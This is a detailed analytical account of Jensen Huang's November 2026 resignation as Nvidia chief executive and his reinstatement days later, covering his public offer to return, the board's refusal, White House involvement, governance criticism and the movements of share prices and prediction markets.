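After Tuesday morning, nobody could reasonably doubt that Huang was willing to return. Whelan summarised the post well, writing that Huang would come back "should he be asked by directors to do so". Yildirim (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says He'd 'Be Honored' to Return as Nvidia CEO*, wrote that Huang would return "if offered" the job, and Freedman (2026), in *Jensen Huang says he would be ‘honored’ to return as Nvidia CEO*, mentioned his "openness to returning" in a summary line. Condon and Chan's word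 "offer" is fair, since the directors only had to agree. "Bid" goes a little too far, because it suggests that Huang had entered a contest for the post.

The post also makes it more likely that Huang had explored a comeback in private, as the Financial Times had reported. People in legal trouble seldom publish a statement like this without talking it over first, at least with a lawyer. But Huang did not mention any conversation with a director, which is the most important omission. The wording could be an appeal to the public against the board's decision, if he had already asked Jones to let him return and been refused, or a polite way of raising the subject, if he had never asked.

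Huang's post was his first public comment on the campaign. He knew about it, was in touch with people who supported him, and was grateful to them. He cited their calls as a reason for the board to act and did not ask them to stop. So he was at least content to let others campaign for him, though this does not show that he organised the effort. He mentioned neither the petition nor the war room, and the post makes the ally's claim that he backed the war room only a little more believable than it was on Sunday.

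It is less clear whether Huang was already contesting a refusal when he posted his offer. The board had said nothing in public, and the report Reuters published the evening before relied on unnamed sources, so it was not an answer from the directors. But Huang, or whoever helped him with the statement, is very unlikely to have missed that report. He therefore had good reason to think the board did not want him, and he probably hoped that he or his supporters could change the directors' minds.

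The offer was harder to ignore because Nvidia was due to present its quarterly results that afternoon. Berkowitz had pointed out on Sunday that these would be the company's first significant public comments since the resignation. The directors had to respond to Huang's post within hours or avoid the subject in front of investors. Huang may not have picked the day for that reason, but after decades of quarterly results as chief executive, he almost certainly knew the schedule.

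### Jones's answer

Jones spoke first on Nvidia's earnings call, the quarterly call on which the company presents its results and takes questions from financial analysts. Before any figures were given, he said that the board had "unanimously accepted his resignation and does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO."

In that sentence, "unanimously" describes the directors' acceptance of the resignation the week before. Jones did not say that every director opposed reinstatement or that they had voted on it, so readers could not conclude from the sentence that the board had unanimously rejected a comeback, though the directors may well have agreed on that too.

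He then ruled out questions about "the circumstances of Jensen's resignation and the ongoing investigation", and added that the board "will communicate further when appropriate". In context, the second remark most naturally refers to the resignation and the investigation, and companies often use this sort of phrase to end discussion of a subject. Some have read more into it in hindsight because of what the board announced six days later.

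Eight analysts asked one question each, and none asked about Huang by name. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest when he asked about keeping talented staff during the leadership transition. Kress replied that employees held "diverse opinions" and that business was continuing as usual. Wright (2026) wrote in *What Does Nvidia Have to Say About Jensen Huang?* that Huang was the last thing Nvidia wanted to discuss in public. Taken literally, Jones's ban did not cover the search for a successor. An analyst could have asked whether Huang might be a candidate once the investigation was over, and investors would have learned a good deal from the reply, or from a refusal to reply. The board's stated position on his return was only half a sentence long. The Straits Times noted that Nvidia's written earnings statement mentioned neither his departure nor a possible comeback.

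Jones said more about the succession. He said the board had hired a search firm and wanted a permanent chief executive as quickly as possible, but would not choose anyone "before finding exactly the right person". He added that the new chief executive would have to handle national security matters "very carefully". Earlier that day, the board had also set up a committee of three directors to oversee national security policy and compliance with export controls. This step addressed Bessent's complaint much more directly than Huang's post had. Trump, who favoured Huang's return, also called the committee "a good idea".

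Reporters described Jones's sentence as a rejection of Huang's offer. In effect it was one, but Jones might have read it out even if Huang had posted nothing. If Reuters' sources were right, the directors held the same position on Monday, and a petition with some 180,000 signatures had already given them a reason to state it publicly.

Either way, if Huang lobbied the directors after Tuesday evening, he would be seeking a return in the strictest sense.

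### How final was the refusal?

The first headlines appeared soon after the call and differed mostly in how strongly they described the refusal. Bond and Ruwitch (2026) used Jones's own verb in *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*. Bonifacic's *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang* (2026), online by 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, was nearly as close to Jones's wording. Others used stronger language, including Duffy and Towfighi's *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call* (2026). Lichtenberg described the chairman as closing the door, and Hanson described Nvidia as shutting it. By the next morning, Global News had published *Nvidia slams the door on former CEO amid blowout earnings report* (2026).

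These headlines turn an intention into a commitment. "Does not intend" is true if the directors had no such plan when Jones spoke, even if they changed their minds a week later. Saying that they ruled out a return, or shut the door on it, suggests that they had settled the matter for good. The headline of Wilde (2026), *Jensen Huang isn't coming back, says Nvidia board*, went furthest, because it attributes to the board a prediction that Jones never made. The summary underneath was much more accurate: Huang would accept reinstatement, "but Nvidia isn't offering it".

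In defence of the headline writers, companies rarely speak more bluntly than this, and a reader on Tuesday night was right to think a return unlikely. Lawyers often put "intend" into statements about plans that nobody expects to change, so the word alone is weak evidence that the directors had doubts. Jones could easily have been less definite by saying that the board was concentrating on its search, or that it would consider every qualified candidate, but he chose to name Huang and turn him down. Some observers had ruled out a return even before the call. Dan Ives, a Wall Street analyst and a prominent enthusiast for Nvidia's shares, told Newsweek on Sunday, "we see no chance Jensen comes back to Nvidia as CEO".

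An unlikely return was still possible, however, and Nvidia's situation gave better reasons for caution than Jones's choice of verb. Kim had not finished his investigation. Huang was due to answer questions from three House committees on December 1, and late on Tuesday he agreed to appear before the Senate Banking Committee too. Even if the directors privately hoped to have him back one day, they would have been foolish to say so on November 17. The board would have refused that day whether it never wanted him back or only wanted to wait, so the refusal is weak evidence for either.

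Condon and Chan allowed for this when they opened by writing that the rejection put any reinstatement to rest "for now". The Straits Times printed a nearly identical sentence, so the two articles probably reflect one writer's judgement. The sentence was the most accurate short description anyone gave of the board's position that evening, because only hiring someone else would have made the refusal final, and Jones gave no date for that.

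## From refusal to reinstatement, November 18 to 23

On Tuesday, November 17, Nvidia's directors did not intend to reinstate Huang, but by Sunday, November 22, they had agreed to do it. Almost nothing about how they changed their minds became public until Monday, when details began to appear in interviews with Trump, reports based on unnamed officials and allies, and a few sentences of Nvidia's announcement. Until then, much of the press wrote as if the comeback had failed, and one article suggested that Huang had stopped trying.

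### Had Huang given up?

That suggestion came from TechRadar's *Nvidia is making boatloads of cash* (Allan, 2026), which covered the company's results and Jones's refusal under a headline that added, "Huang seems to have given up". It appeared at 6:55 a.m. Eastern time on Wednesday, November 18, about 14 hours after Jones spoke. A summary line makes clear that the phrase is about Huang, not the board or his supporters: "Even Huang himself appears to have admitted defeat at this point."

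Huang would have had to say something to admit defeat, but neither line quotes him or mentions a source. In his post of the previous morning, which Yildirim and many others had reported, he had offered to return if the board wanted him. "Seems" and "appears" suggest that the writer was interpreting. He may have thought the offer had lapsed because the board had answered that it did not want Huang back. Or he may have noticed that Huang had not protested. That would mean very little, because it was not yet 4 a.m. in California, where Nvidia has its headquarters, and Huang had had only one evening to respond.

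A day earlier, before Huang posted his offer, Allan had written about growing support for him, including messages on a huge screen on the Taipei 101 skyscraper. Huang's best-known act between the two articles was to say he would take the job, so the phrase is very weak evidence that he had stopped wanting it.

Other coverage treated the matter as closed without making any claim about Huang's state of mind. Benchmark.pl's *Koniec spekulacji o powrocie Jensena Huanga. NVIDIA stawia sprawę jasno* (2026), published in Poland a few hours before the TechRadar piece, announced in its headline that speculation about his return was over because Nvidia had made its position clear. Its summary mentions that Huang was ready to come back. TechRadar's page also carries an alternative title, in which Nvidia "confirms Huang is out for good". That is a claim about the company, and it overstates a statement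 that Jones did make.

Huang may have despaired for a day or two, since nobody has published a daily record of his week. If he did, he recovered quickly.

### What a reader could see

Little that happened in public between Wednesday and Friday made a reversal look likely. The Associated Press article *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that California's Department of Justice said on Thursday it was asking Nvidia whether advanced chips or confidential information might have gone to China, and whether the company had misled investors and the public. This gave directors who were nervous about rehiring a chief executive during several investigations another reason for concern.

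Trump was the most powerful person who wanted Huang back, and his preference was well known. He was in China for a summit. Nvidia's shares were falling. Bessent's later remark that Huang was "on the outside now" looks like a hint in hindsight, but at the time it could have been taken as a joke.

The Financial Times reported after the reinstatement that Huang's allies had begun lobbying privately for his return within hours of his resignation. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) retells that report and names Uber founder Travis Kalanick and Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood as members of the group. The newspaper had first described this war room on November 15, but the version Reuters carried named no members.

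*Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026), an Associated Press account, reports that Trump also began manoeuvring behind the scenes almost immediately after November 12. Trump hinted at this on November 23, when he told CNBC that the directors were "a lot easier to convince" on Sunday than "a week and a half ago". He may have meant that he had tried then and failed, or only that he would have failed if he had tried. But on the day Nvidia announced the resignation, he posted that only Tim Cook could replace Huang, which would be odd if he was already lobbying for Huang's return. An early start is therefore plausible, but its exact date is unclear.

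If Trump did press the directors in those first days, they resisted at least until Jones spoke on November 17. That would count against the view that a word from the president was enough to sway them.

### The weekend of November 21 and 22

The New York Times report by Maggie Haberman, Jonathan Swan and Julian E. Barnes, which Stanciuc summarises, gives the most detailed account of the weekend. Trump came back from China at the end of the week and asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang. Vance spoke with Huang privately over the weekend, then worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not see Huang as a national security threat, and a statement that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Only a few senior officials knew about the talks.

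Trump told the Times that he had first consulted the attorney general, Todd Blanche, and the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton. "I had to go to them before I recommended this," he said, because he could not push for Huang and then see somebody indicted. This is the firmest part of the story because Trump said it on the record. It also shows that he wanted to avoid the embarrassment of an indictment after vouching for Huang, a narrower aim than finding out everything about Huang's dealings.

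The Financial Times reported that one of Huang's allies set up a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance. This may well be the private conversation reported in the Times, as described by someone in Huang's camp instead of someone in the White House. In the Times account, the president sent Vance to Huang, while in the Financial Times account, Huang's ally brought the two men together. Both can be accurate, because Trump may have wanted the conversation and an ally may have arranged it. Representatives of Huang and Vance declined to comment to the Times.

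Either way, Huang cooperated with the effort to get his job back by spending 45 minutes on the phone with the vice president, on a call that a supporter had arranged. Before the refusal, the only evidence that he supported the war room was one ally's word.

Vance, who had worked in Silicon Valley before entering politics, also dealt with the directors. A person familiar with the matter told Madhani and Rugaber that he became more involved over the weekend, and that the White House thought he had the stature to help board members overcome their reservations. In the same article, they name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Bessent among the advisers who helped persuade the board. Bessent had attacked Nvidia only a week earlier, and his change of side meant the directors no longer faced the administration's most senior critic of a comeback.

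Trump then made the case himself. The news site Semafor reported on Monday that he had dialled into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* attributes Semafor's report to "a person familiar with the matter", while the Business Times' *Nvidia’s board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang’s backers* (2026) attributes it to "people", so one of them has the number of sources wrong. The discrepancy matters less because Trump soon confirmed much of the story. In the title of a video accompanying CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return*, he says he called into the meeting.

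The directors settled on Huang's return on Sunday afternoon, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026) retells Bloomberg's report. *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal* (Kahl, 2026), a critical essay, also dates the unanimous vote to Sunday. Some writers therefore count five days between the refusal and the reversal, while others count six because they count to the announcement on Monday.

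Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's top executives did not know until the last minute, and the Financial Times reported that Kress, who was running the company at the time, had no part in the talks. The directors may have feared leaks or thought it unfair to consult Kress about her own replacement. But they decided without advice from the people who knew most about how the company was coping without Huang.

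By Tuesday several news organisations had described the weekend from their own reporting. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* also reports that administration officials strategised over the weekend and offered assurances to the company. The accounts agree on the outline, which supports it much better than one story repeated by many outlets would. Still, many of the informants seem to have been close to the White House or to Huang, and both had won. Accounts from the directors' side might give the president a smaller part, but none of the ten directors commented when the Associated Press asked.

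### What Nvidia announced

NVIDIA announced on Monday, November 23, that Huang was returning as president, chief executive and a director, effective immediately. Stanciuc's (2026) report on the announcement, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*, was online by 9:13 a.m. Eastern time. The announcement gives the board's reasons in two sentences.

According to the first, the directors voted unanimously "following a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang", which left them satisfied about his "candor and ability to lead". According to the second, they were confident that his return posed no national security risk because of what senior US officials had told them.

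The word "candor" is unexpected. Few people had doubted that Huang could run Nvidia, but a board says it is satisfied with somebody's candor when it has had reason to wonder about it. The timing of the resignation suggests a possible reason. Huang's email of November 8 had not mentioned the relationship with a vice-president that the New York Times reported three days later. If the directors learned of it from a reporter, they would have been angry about his silence as well as the relationship. This is a guess, but it would explain why they wanted to talk to him at length before trusting him again.

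The announcement does not include the dates of the meetings or who asked for them. Some might have taken place before the refusal, but it is unlikely that all did, because a board that was already satisfied on Tuesday would hardly have sent its chairman out to turn Huang down. So Huang almost certainly discussed his return with the directors after they had publicly refused it, which is seeking the job in the strictest sense. It is unclear whether he requested those conversations or agreed to them when the board or the White House suggested it.

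Jones's quoted statement closely follows the conditions in Huang's offer. Jones said that reinstatement was in the best interests of "our stockholders, employees, partners and customers". He did not include America in that list, but the sentence on national security had already covered it. Huang said he was honored to return, as he had earlier said he would be. He thanked employees, shareholders and industry leaders for their "extraordinary support", a clear acknowledgement of the campaign, which he had neither joined nor discouraged in public.

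Kress gave up the title of interim chief executive and remained chief financial officer, a job she had kept throughout. Jones stayed on as chair, a position nobody had held before Huang left. The board also began a search for a chief compliance officer, a new post, and said that its committee on national security and export controls was hiring lawyers with experience in the field. These measures address some of Bessent's complaints and would have been sensible whoever became chief executive.

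Mollman pointed out that the statement did not name the officials who had given the assurances. Trump named them the same morning, listing himself first.

### Trump takes the credit

"I spoke to them," Trump told CNBC on Monday, in remarks that Madhani and Rugaber quote. "Let me just put it that way. And I convinced them." The White House communications director, Steven Cheung, told Newsweek that the president had been "totally involved". ChinaTechNews reposted a partial transcript of the CNBC interview, *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), which shows more fully what Trump thought he had done.

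Trump said he had been speaking to the board "directly and indirectly", although he thought he knew only one member, "maybe". He said the directors had asked for assurance on national security, "and we gave them assurance, at least with everything we know". This agrees with Nvidia's announcement and adds that the board made the request. But Nvidia said the government provided information on one subject and the directors then made up their own minds, whereas Trump described persuasion and told CNBC that the board had decided "to do what we wanted to do".

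Neither Trump nor the directors are neutral witnesses. Trump enjoys taking credit, and the stock market was soaring by the time he spoke. The directors have a legal duty to exercise their own judgement, which gave them good reason to describe the president's part as advice. Their decision to mention the government in the announcement suggests that the assurance was important to them, since they could have left it out and including it was bound to bring accusations that they had yielded.

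The assurance sounded weaker as Trump explained it. He said that officials had done "a pretty good investigation" and felt that Huang himself was "exonerated", then added, "I don't know what word you want to use." If Nvidia sold chips to customers who passed them on, he said, "that's a problem that they may have into the future. Who knows." A similar question was at the centre of the Megaspeed case and was still open. When the interviewer, Eamon Javers, cited New York Times reporting that the businesswoman had been in contact with a Chinese intelligence officer during the relationship, Trump replied, "Well, who isn't in contact?" He argued that losing Huang's brain would be a far bigger threat.

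An unnamed person gave The Business Times a more sober account (*Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump*, 2026). The person said that Trump and Vance had been briefed on the security side of the case and had seen no evidence that Huang had broken the law or jeopardised national security. Trump also believed, according to the person, that working closely with Huang gave the government its best chance of protecting national security. The lack of evidence seen by officials does not exonerate Huang. Trump had promised only a week earlier to look into whether the businesswoman was a spy, and although officials may have started on the question before then, they had not had long to investigate.

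Trump also had personal interests at stake. His latest financial disclosure put his Nvidia holdings at between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025, Madhani and Rugaber report. A year earlier they were worth at most $1.3 million. The White House says that outside institutions manage the money with computer models and that neither he nor his family can influence the trades. Even if that is true, he could still want a stock he knows he owns to go up. Huang was also a large donor to Trump's White House ballroom. None of this proves a motive, and Trump had many political reasons to want a strong Nvidia, but his stake in the company makes him a less reliable source for an assurance about its founder.

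In the interview, Trump also commented on the older dispute over whether Huang chose to resign. Asked about the board, he said that Huang had left, but maybe because the directors forced him to, and added, "Probably so. That's actually what did happen." Trump had talked to the directors, so he was better placed than most people to know. But he went from "maybe" to certainty in three short sentences without giving a reason, so his remark adds only a little to the evidence that Huang's resignation was not a free choice.

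### Why the board changed its mind

The directors refused Huang on Tuesday and took him back on Sunday, so a pressure that was already at full strength on Tuesday cannot by itself explain why they changed their decision.

The weakness in explaining the reinstatement by employee pressure is that both the petition and Khalil's letter were public before Jones spoke. The campaign's count of current employees did rise by about a thousand between Monday and Friday, but a board that had resisted the first 9,000 was unlikely to give in to another thousand. Employees may have worn the directors down, or unreported resignations may have frightened them. It counts slightly against this that Nvidia's executives were excluded from the talks. If the directors had been acting mainly out of fear for the workforce, its managers would have been natural people to ask.

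Pressure from investors fits the timing better. The shares fell during the week after the refusal, and Trump said that the fall made the directors easier to persuade. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Totally involved'* that the fall also influenced Trump, though less than the "long term" did. Directors also find a falling price hard to ignore because they answer to shareholders. But no director has said that the price affected the vote, and the announcement does not mention it. Only Trump has spoken on record about its effect on the board, and he has long treated the stock market as a measure of his own success.

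The government's assurance arrived over the weekend, just before the decision. Nvidia cited it in writing as a reason, Trump confirmed it on television, and several newspapers reported it independently. It also addressed the governance experts' warning about rehiring Huang too early, since the worst risk was that the government might charge him or declare him a danger. If the attorney general and the intelligence chief expected neither, the directors could accept the risk of rehiring him.

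That assurance is hard to separate from pressure, however, because both came from the same people. The government controls Nvidia's exports and, under an earlier deal, takes 15% of the company's revenue from sales of older chips to China. When the head of that government joins a board meeting by phone, he puts pressure on the directors even if he makes no threat. They might have been both relieved by what he told them about Huang and afraid to refuse him, and they may not know themselves which feeling decided the vote.

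The evidence for Huang's own talks with the directors comes mostly from Nvidia, which listed them first. Only Huang and the board know what he said, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust. It is still plausible. No president could have told the directors whether Huang had been honest with them, and ten people who had lost confidence in him would probably want to hear from him before voting unanimously to work for his success. The talks look like a necessary step, though they may not have started the reversal.

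Kahl looks further back and asks why the board seemed unable to offer investors a credible alternative to Huang. After 33 years, Nvidia had no designated successor, and a search less than two weeks old had produced no public candidate. This explains why the directors had so little reason to hold out, though not why they moved on Sunday rather than a month later. If a strong successor had been ready to sign, the board could have responded to the falling share price by appointing that person.

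The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* weighs these influences in much the same way. It says that shareholders, thousands of employees and many Silicon Valley figures had called for Huang's return, but that Trump ultimately "set the stage" for it. This account seems right but incomplete. Most likely, the falling shares and the lack of a successor made the directors doubt their refusal, then the White House removed their main objection while making its own wishes very clear, and finally the conversations with Huang allowed them to agree to his return.

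The evidence doesn't rule out that some directors may have wanted Huang back from the beginning and refused on Tuesday only because the legal risk was too great. The assurance would then have allowed them to do what they already wanted, rather than pressured them into it. Trump's description of the board as "very, very reasonable" and the unanimous vote after a single weekend would fit this explanation, but they would also fit directors who had lost their nerve.

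### The board under fire

Technology leaders applauded the reinstatement, but most corporate governance specialists did not. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at the Johns Hopkins business school, told Huamani and Chan that it was "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and that shareholders should demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College said the directors should have heard the president out and kept looking for a new chief executive. He thought they had endangered the company, because Huang has now seen "that he can do anything he wants".

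Cohan's objection is the more serious for Nvidia's future. Directors control a chief executive mainly through their power to dismiss him, and that power restrains him only if he believes they might use it and keep him out. Huang now knows that they could not keep him out for two weeks. He did, however, lose the job, apologise publicly to the board and return under a separate chair, with a compliance officer due to join. Those eleven days may have frightened him more than Cohan allows. But if the directors ever need to dismiss him again, it will be much harder.

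Others were more troubled by the president's role. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist at the University of Delaware, called it "the mark of crony capitalism". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, saw it as part of a familiar playbook of interfering in management decisions, according to The Business Times. In *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, Osmonbekov (2026) compared it with the administration's dealings with Intel and U.S. Steel, and quoted an expert who called the pattern "chaotic state capitalism". The government had taken stakes in those companies. If Trump did choose the chief executive of a firm in which the government holds no stake, that would go further.

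Trump defended the directors, saying they had been in "a very bad position" and had acted responsibly. Another board, he said, "would have fought it". Critics would say that this last remark supports their case.

Some of the criticism concerned the directors themselves. Nada Kakabadse, a professor at Henley Business School, told Huamani and Chan that nobody should sit on a board for more than eight years, because after that directors are no longer really independent. Five of Nvidia's ten directors have served longer than that. Mark Stevens, Tench Coxe and Jones joined in 1993, Brooke Seawell in 1997 and Dawn Hudson in 2013. Stevens and Coxe were early investors, and Jones and Seawell had been senior executives at Synopsys.

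The directors' old ties to Huang are a fair reason for suspicion, but they don't explain the reversal, because the same ten people accepted his resignation and voted to undo it. If the long-serving directors had acted out of loyalty, they could have protected him on November 11, when a majority of the board would have been enough.

### An investigation with the verdict half given

Nvidia said on November 23 that the independent directors' investigation "will proceed to conclusion" and that Huang fully supported it. The announcement included no end date for the investigation and no promise to publish the findings.

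The investigation needed to continue, but the reinstatement made its position awkward. It concerns whether a foreign intelligence effort targeted Huang and what came of it. The board has now said it is confident, on the government's word, that his return poses no national security risk, and Jones has expressed "every confidence" in him. The committee's members voted for both. Kim and his colleagues can still investigate honestly, and the directors can still act on what they find. But an unfavourable report would force the committee to admit that it had voted too soon, and Huang is again on the board with its members.

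Senator Elizabeth Warren, the incoming chair of the Senate Banking Committee, called the decision "reckless" and said that Huang, Nvidia's executives and its directors "still owe Congress answers". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted Huang and the board to testify in public. When the board reinstated Huang, he had not yet made the appearances before Congress that he had agreed to.

California's inquiry may be the hardest for Nvidia to influence, because it does not depend on Washington. On November 24, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told CNBC that Trump's intervention "does not bode well for enforcement of the law" by the federal government. The assurance Vance sought for the board came from federal officials and could not bind Bonta.

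## What share prices and prediction markets made of the reports

Investors and bettors had money at stake, so market prices give some idea of how seriously they took each report. The reinstatement surprised them. Nvidia's shares rose 31.48% that day. Contracts on Huang becoming the next chief executive had cost less than 20 cents in every figure published from the days before, and they rose to nearly a dollar within minutes. The earlier comeback reports had much smaller effects, which are hard to separate from everything else happening to Nvidia.

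### What the contracts covered

Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract costs 40 cents, traders treat the event as roughly 40% likely. They can also bet against the event, or sell their contracts before the outcome is known.

On Polymarket, a contract called "Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?" opened at 4:17 p.m. Eastern time on November 12, the day Nvidia announced his resignation. It had three deadlines: the end of November, the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. A return in November would pay out on "yes" shares for all three, so those for the later deadlines cost more. Around November 14 the odds, calculated as midpoints between the buying and selling prices, were 5.8%, 10.8% and 31%. Buying a "yes" share for November cost 6.8 cents, and a "no" share cost 95.3 cents.

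Both exchanges also offered a contract on who would be Nvidia's next chief executive. Kress's interim appointment did not settle either contract. *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that after Nvidia announced her appointment, Kalshi traders gave her a 19% chance, behind Ian Buck at 37%. The code for Kalshi's contract ends in "29JAN", which suggests it could have stayed open until January 2029.

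The two questions could have had different answers. If the board had hired Haas and Huang had come back to replace him in 2027, Huang would have rejoined Nvidia by Polymarket's last deadline, but Haas would have been the next chief executive. Huang might also have counted as having rejoined without getting his old job back. Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Reportedly Isn't Considering Bringing Jensen Huang Back*, described the year-end odds as those of Huang "holding a formal role", which could include a seat on the board.

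*Nvidia stock teeters again* (Pringle, 2026) reported odds of 40% on November 16 that Huang would rejoin Nvidia by the end of 2027. *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported odds of 11% on the evening of November 22 that he would be the next chief executive. Because the figures measure different outcomes, they don't show whether his odds of returning fell after the board's refusal.

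The change is much smaller when each contract is compared with its own earlier odds. Pringle reported that Kalshi's odds of Huang being the next chief executive were 18% on the morning of November 16. They were about 11% by Friday, November 20, according to Shalev (2026), in *Someone could pocket $261,000 on a Kalshi bet on Huang’s Return*. Polymarket's odds of a return by year-end were 12% on November 16 and 10% early on November 23, the latter according to Verbalaitis (2026), in *‘Suspicious’ Polymarket Accounts Cash In on Sex-Mad CEO’s Return*. The odds may have dipped further between those dates. Still, traders thought a return was unlikely before the refusal and only a little less likely afterwards, although headlines presented the refusal as final.

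The 40% figure was also weak evidence. In the snapshot from about November 14, traders had put only about $39,000 into the 2027 deadline, so a few people could have moved its price. Pringle's headline misreported the figure as "40% of prediction market bettors" expecting a return. The figure was a price, which one wealthy trader can push up even if most bettors doubt a return.

### A bet at 13 cents

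Shalev, who writes the newsletter The Narativ, found that Kalshi recorded purchases of 300,000 contracts on Huang becoming the next chief executive, for $39,000, in a single second at 4:10:46 p.m. on Sunday, November 22.

The buyer paid $39,000 for 300,000 contracts, or 13 cents each, which implies a probability of about 13%. The contracts would pay $300,000 if Huang got the job, a gain of $261,000 before fees, and nothing if he didn't.

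Such a bet makes sense for anyone who thinks the true chance is higher than 13%. At a true chance of 20%, the contracts would be worth $60,000 on average, or $21,000 more than they cost. The buyer doesn't need to know that Huang will return, or even think it likely. Whoever took the other side stood to lose $261,000, so at least one trader was confident enough in the opposite outcome to risk far more than the buyer did. The purchases may also have come from several people, since the record establishes only that they happened in the same second.

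### Prices and odds, day by day

Nvidia's regular trading session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Eastern time. Premarket and after-hours trading has fewer buyers and sellers, so prices can move a long way and then reverse. The shares' gain also changed during the regular session on November 23. A CNBC screen that Shalev reproduced showed them up 34.8% at 10:38 a.m., but The Bull's *Nvidia Shares Coming Off Record Day, But What Comes Next?* (2026) reported that they closed up 31.48% at $165.05.

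The timing also matters for the rise in Nvidia's shares after its results on November 17. *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the shares were up 2.3% at 4:26 p.m., before Jones had spoken. *黄仁勋卸任后首次表态* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, later put the after-hours gain at more than 5%, which is consistent with a reported 5.2%. Neither figure is based on a closing price.

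Two closing prices in the table are calculations. Ehsan reported that the shares fell 4.12% to $156.14 on Monday, November 16, which implies a close of about $162.85 the previous Friday. The gain on November 23 implies a close of about $125.53 on Friday, November 20. The resulting fall for the week is 22.9%, which matches the "nearly 23%" in Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026). The figures in the first row come from Grigera Naón's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (2026).

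| Date | Report or statement | Nvidia shares | Odds | Source for prices and odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 9 | Huang's admission and the board investigation, announced the day before | down nearly 10% during the day | 16% that he leaves by year-end (Polymarket) | Grigera Naón |
| Nov 12 | Nvidia announces the resignation | down about 5% in the morning, at about $165 | Buck 37%, Kress 19% as next chief executive (Kalshi) | Grigera Naón |
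| Nov 13–14 | Petition; Gerstner and Baker's letter | about $162.85 at Friday's close | return by year-end 10.8%, by end of 2027 31% (Polymarket) | Ehsan; Polymarket |
| Nov 16, early | Financial Times report of the day before | down 2% premarket | return by year-end 12%, by end of 2027 40% (Polymarket); next chief executive 18% (Kalshi) | Pringle |
| Nov 16 | Trump "would not mind"; board reportedly not considering a return | down 4.12% at the close, at $156.14 | return by year-end about 11%, before the report about the board | Ehsan |
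| Nov 17 | Huang's offer, then record results, then the refusal | up 2.3% after hours before the refusal, over 5% at a later reading | no figure | Phillips; 东方财富网 |
| Nov 20 | No new statement on a return | about $125.53 at the close | next chief executive about 11% (Kalshi) | The Bull; Shalev |
| Nov 22, evening | Trump calls publicly for reinstatement that night | market closed | next chief executive about 11% (Polymarket) | Grigera Naón |
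| Nov 23, early | Nothing yet from Nvidia | no figure | return by Nov 30 3%, by year-end 10%; next chief executive about 19% (all Polymarket) | Verbalaitis; Grigera Naón |
| Nov 23 | Nvidia announces the reinstatement | up 31.48% at the close, at $165.05 | next chief executive 97% (Polymarket), 100% (Kalshi) | The Bull; Grigera Naón; Shalev |

### Did the comeback reports move the shares?

Bad news about Huang could clearly move Nvidia's share price. On November 9, Nvidia sank over the investigation while most stocks rallied and the Dow Jones index gained 1,104 points, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Sinks*. Since the wider market rose that day, Nvidia's fall of nearly 10% almost certainly came from the scandal.

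The evidence for November 16 is much weaker. Pringle's headline, based on the 2% premarket drop, has Nvidia's stock falling "on reports Jensen Huang is plotting a comeback". But Ehsan's figures show the shares near $163.20 soon after the opening, slightly above Friday's close, so the drop had disappeared by the time most investors could trade. It would also be strange if investors disliked the prospect of Huang's return one Monday, then added almost a third to the company's value when he returned the next.

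CNBC reported at 12:38 p.m., citing one anonymous person, that the board was not considering Huang's return. This was hours before Reuters published its version with three sources. The shares hit their low for the day, $155.01, about an hour after CNBC's report. The timing suggests a link, but the shares had been drifting down since the opening, and the year-end odds had already fallen from about 20% to 11% before CNBC published anything. Investors also had other reasons to sell. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) reports that Washington restricted the rental of American chips to Chinese companies that day. Two government departments confirmed the criminal investigation into Megaspeed the same day, and Bessent had accused Nvidia of suspect sales the day before. The shares did fall 4.12%, but nobody can say how much of that was due to the reports about Huang's return.

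The after-hours rise on November 17 had more to do with the results than with Huang's offer. His post had been public since the morning, so investors had most of the day to react to it, whereas the 2.3% gain came within half an hour of the market's close. Revenue was $115.8 billion, more than double the figure of a year earlier, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the current quarter. 东方财富网 put Huang's post and the results in one headline above the share-price gain, which makes it easy to credit him with both the results and the gain. Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) also paired the strong results with the refusal. Because the results and the refusal were released together that evening, their separate effects on the share price are hard to measure.

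### The fall after the refusal

Nvidia's shares fell by about $31, or a fifth of their value, between Monday's close and Friday's. Trump later said that the drop made the directors easier to persuade. The prediction-market odds suggest that investors' reaction to the board turning Huang away accounted for a small part of it.

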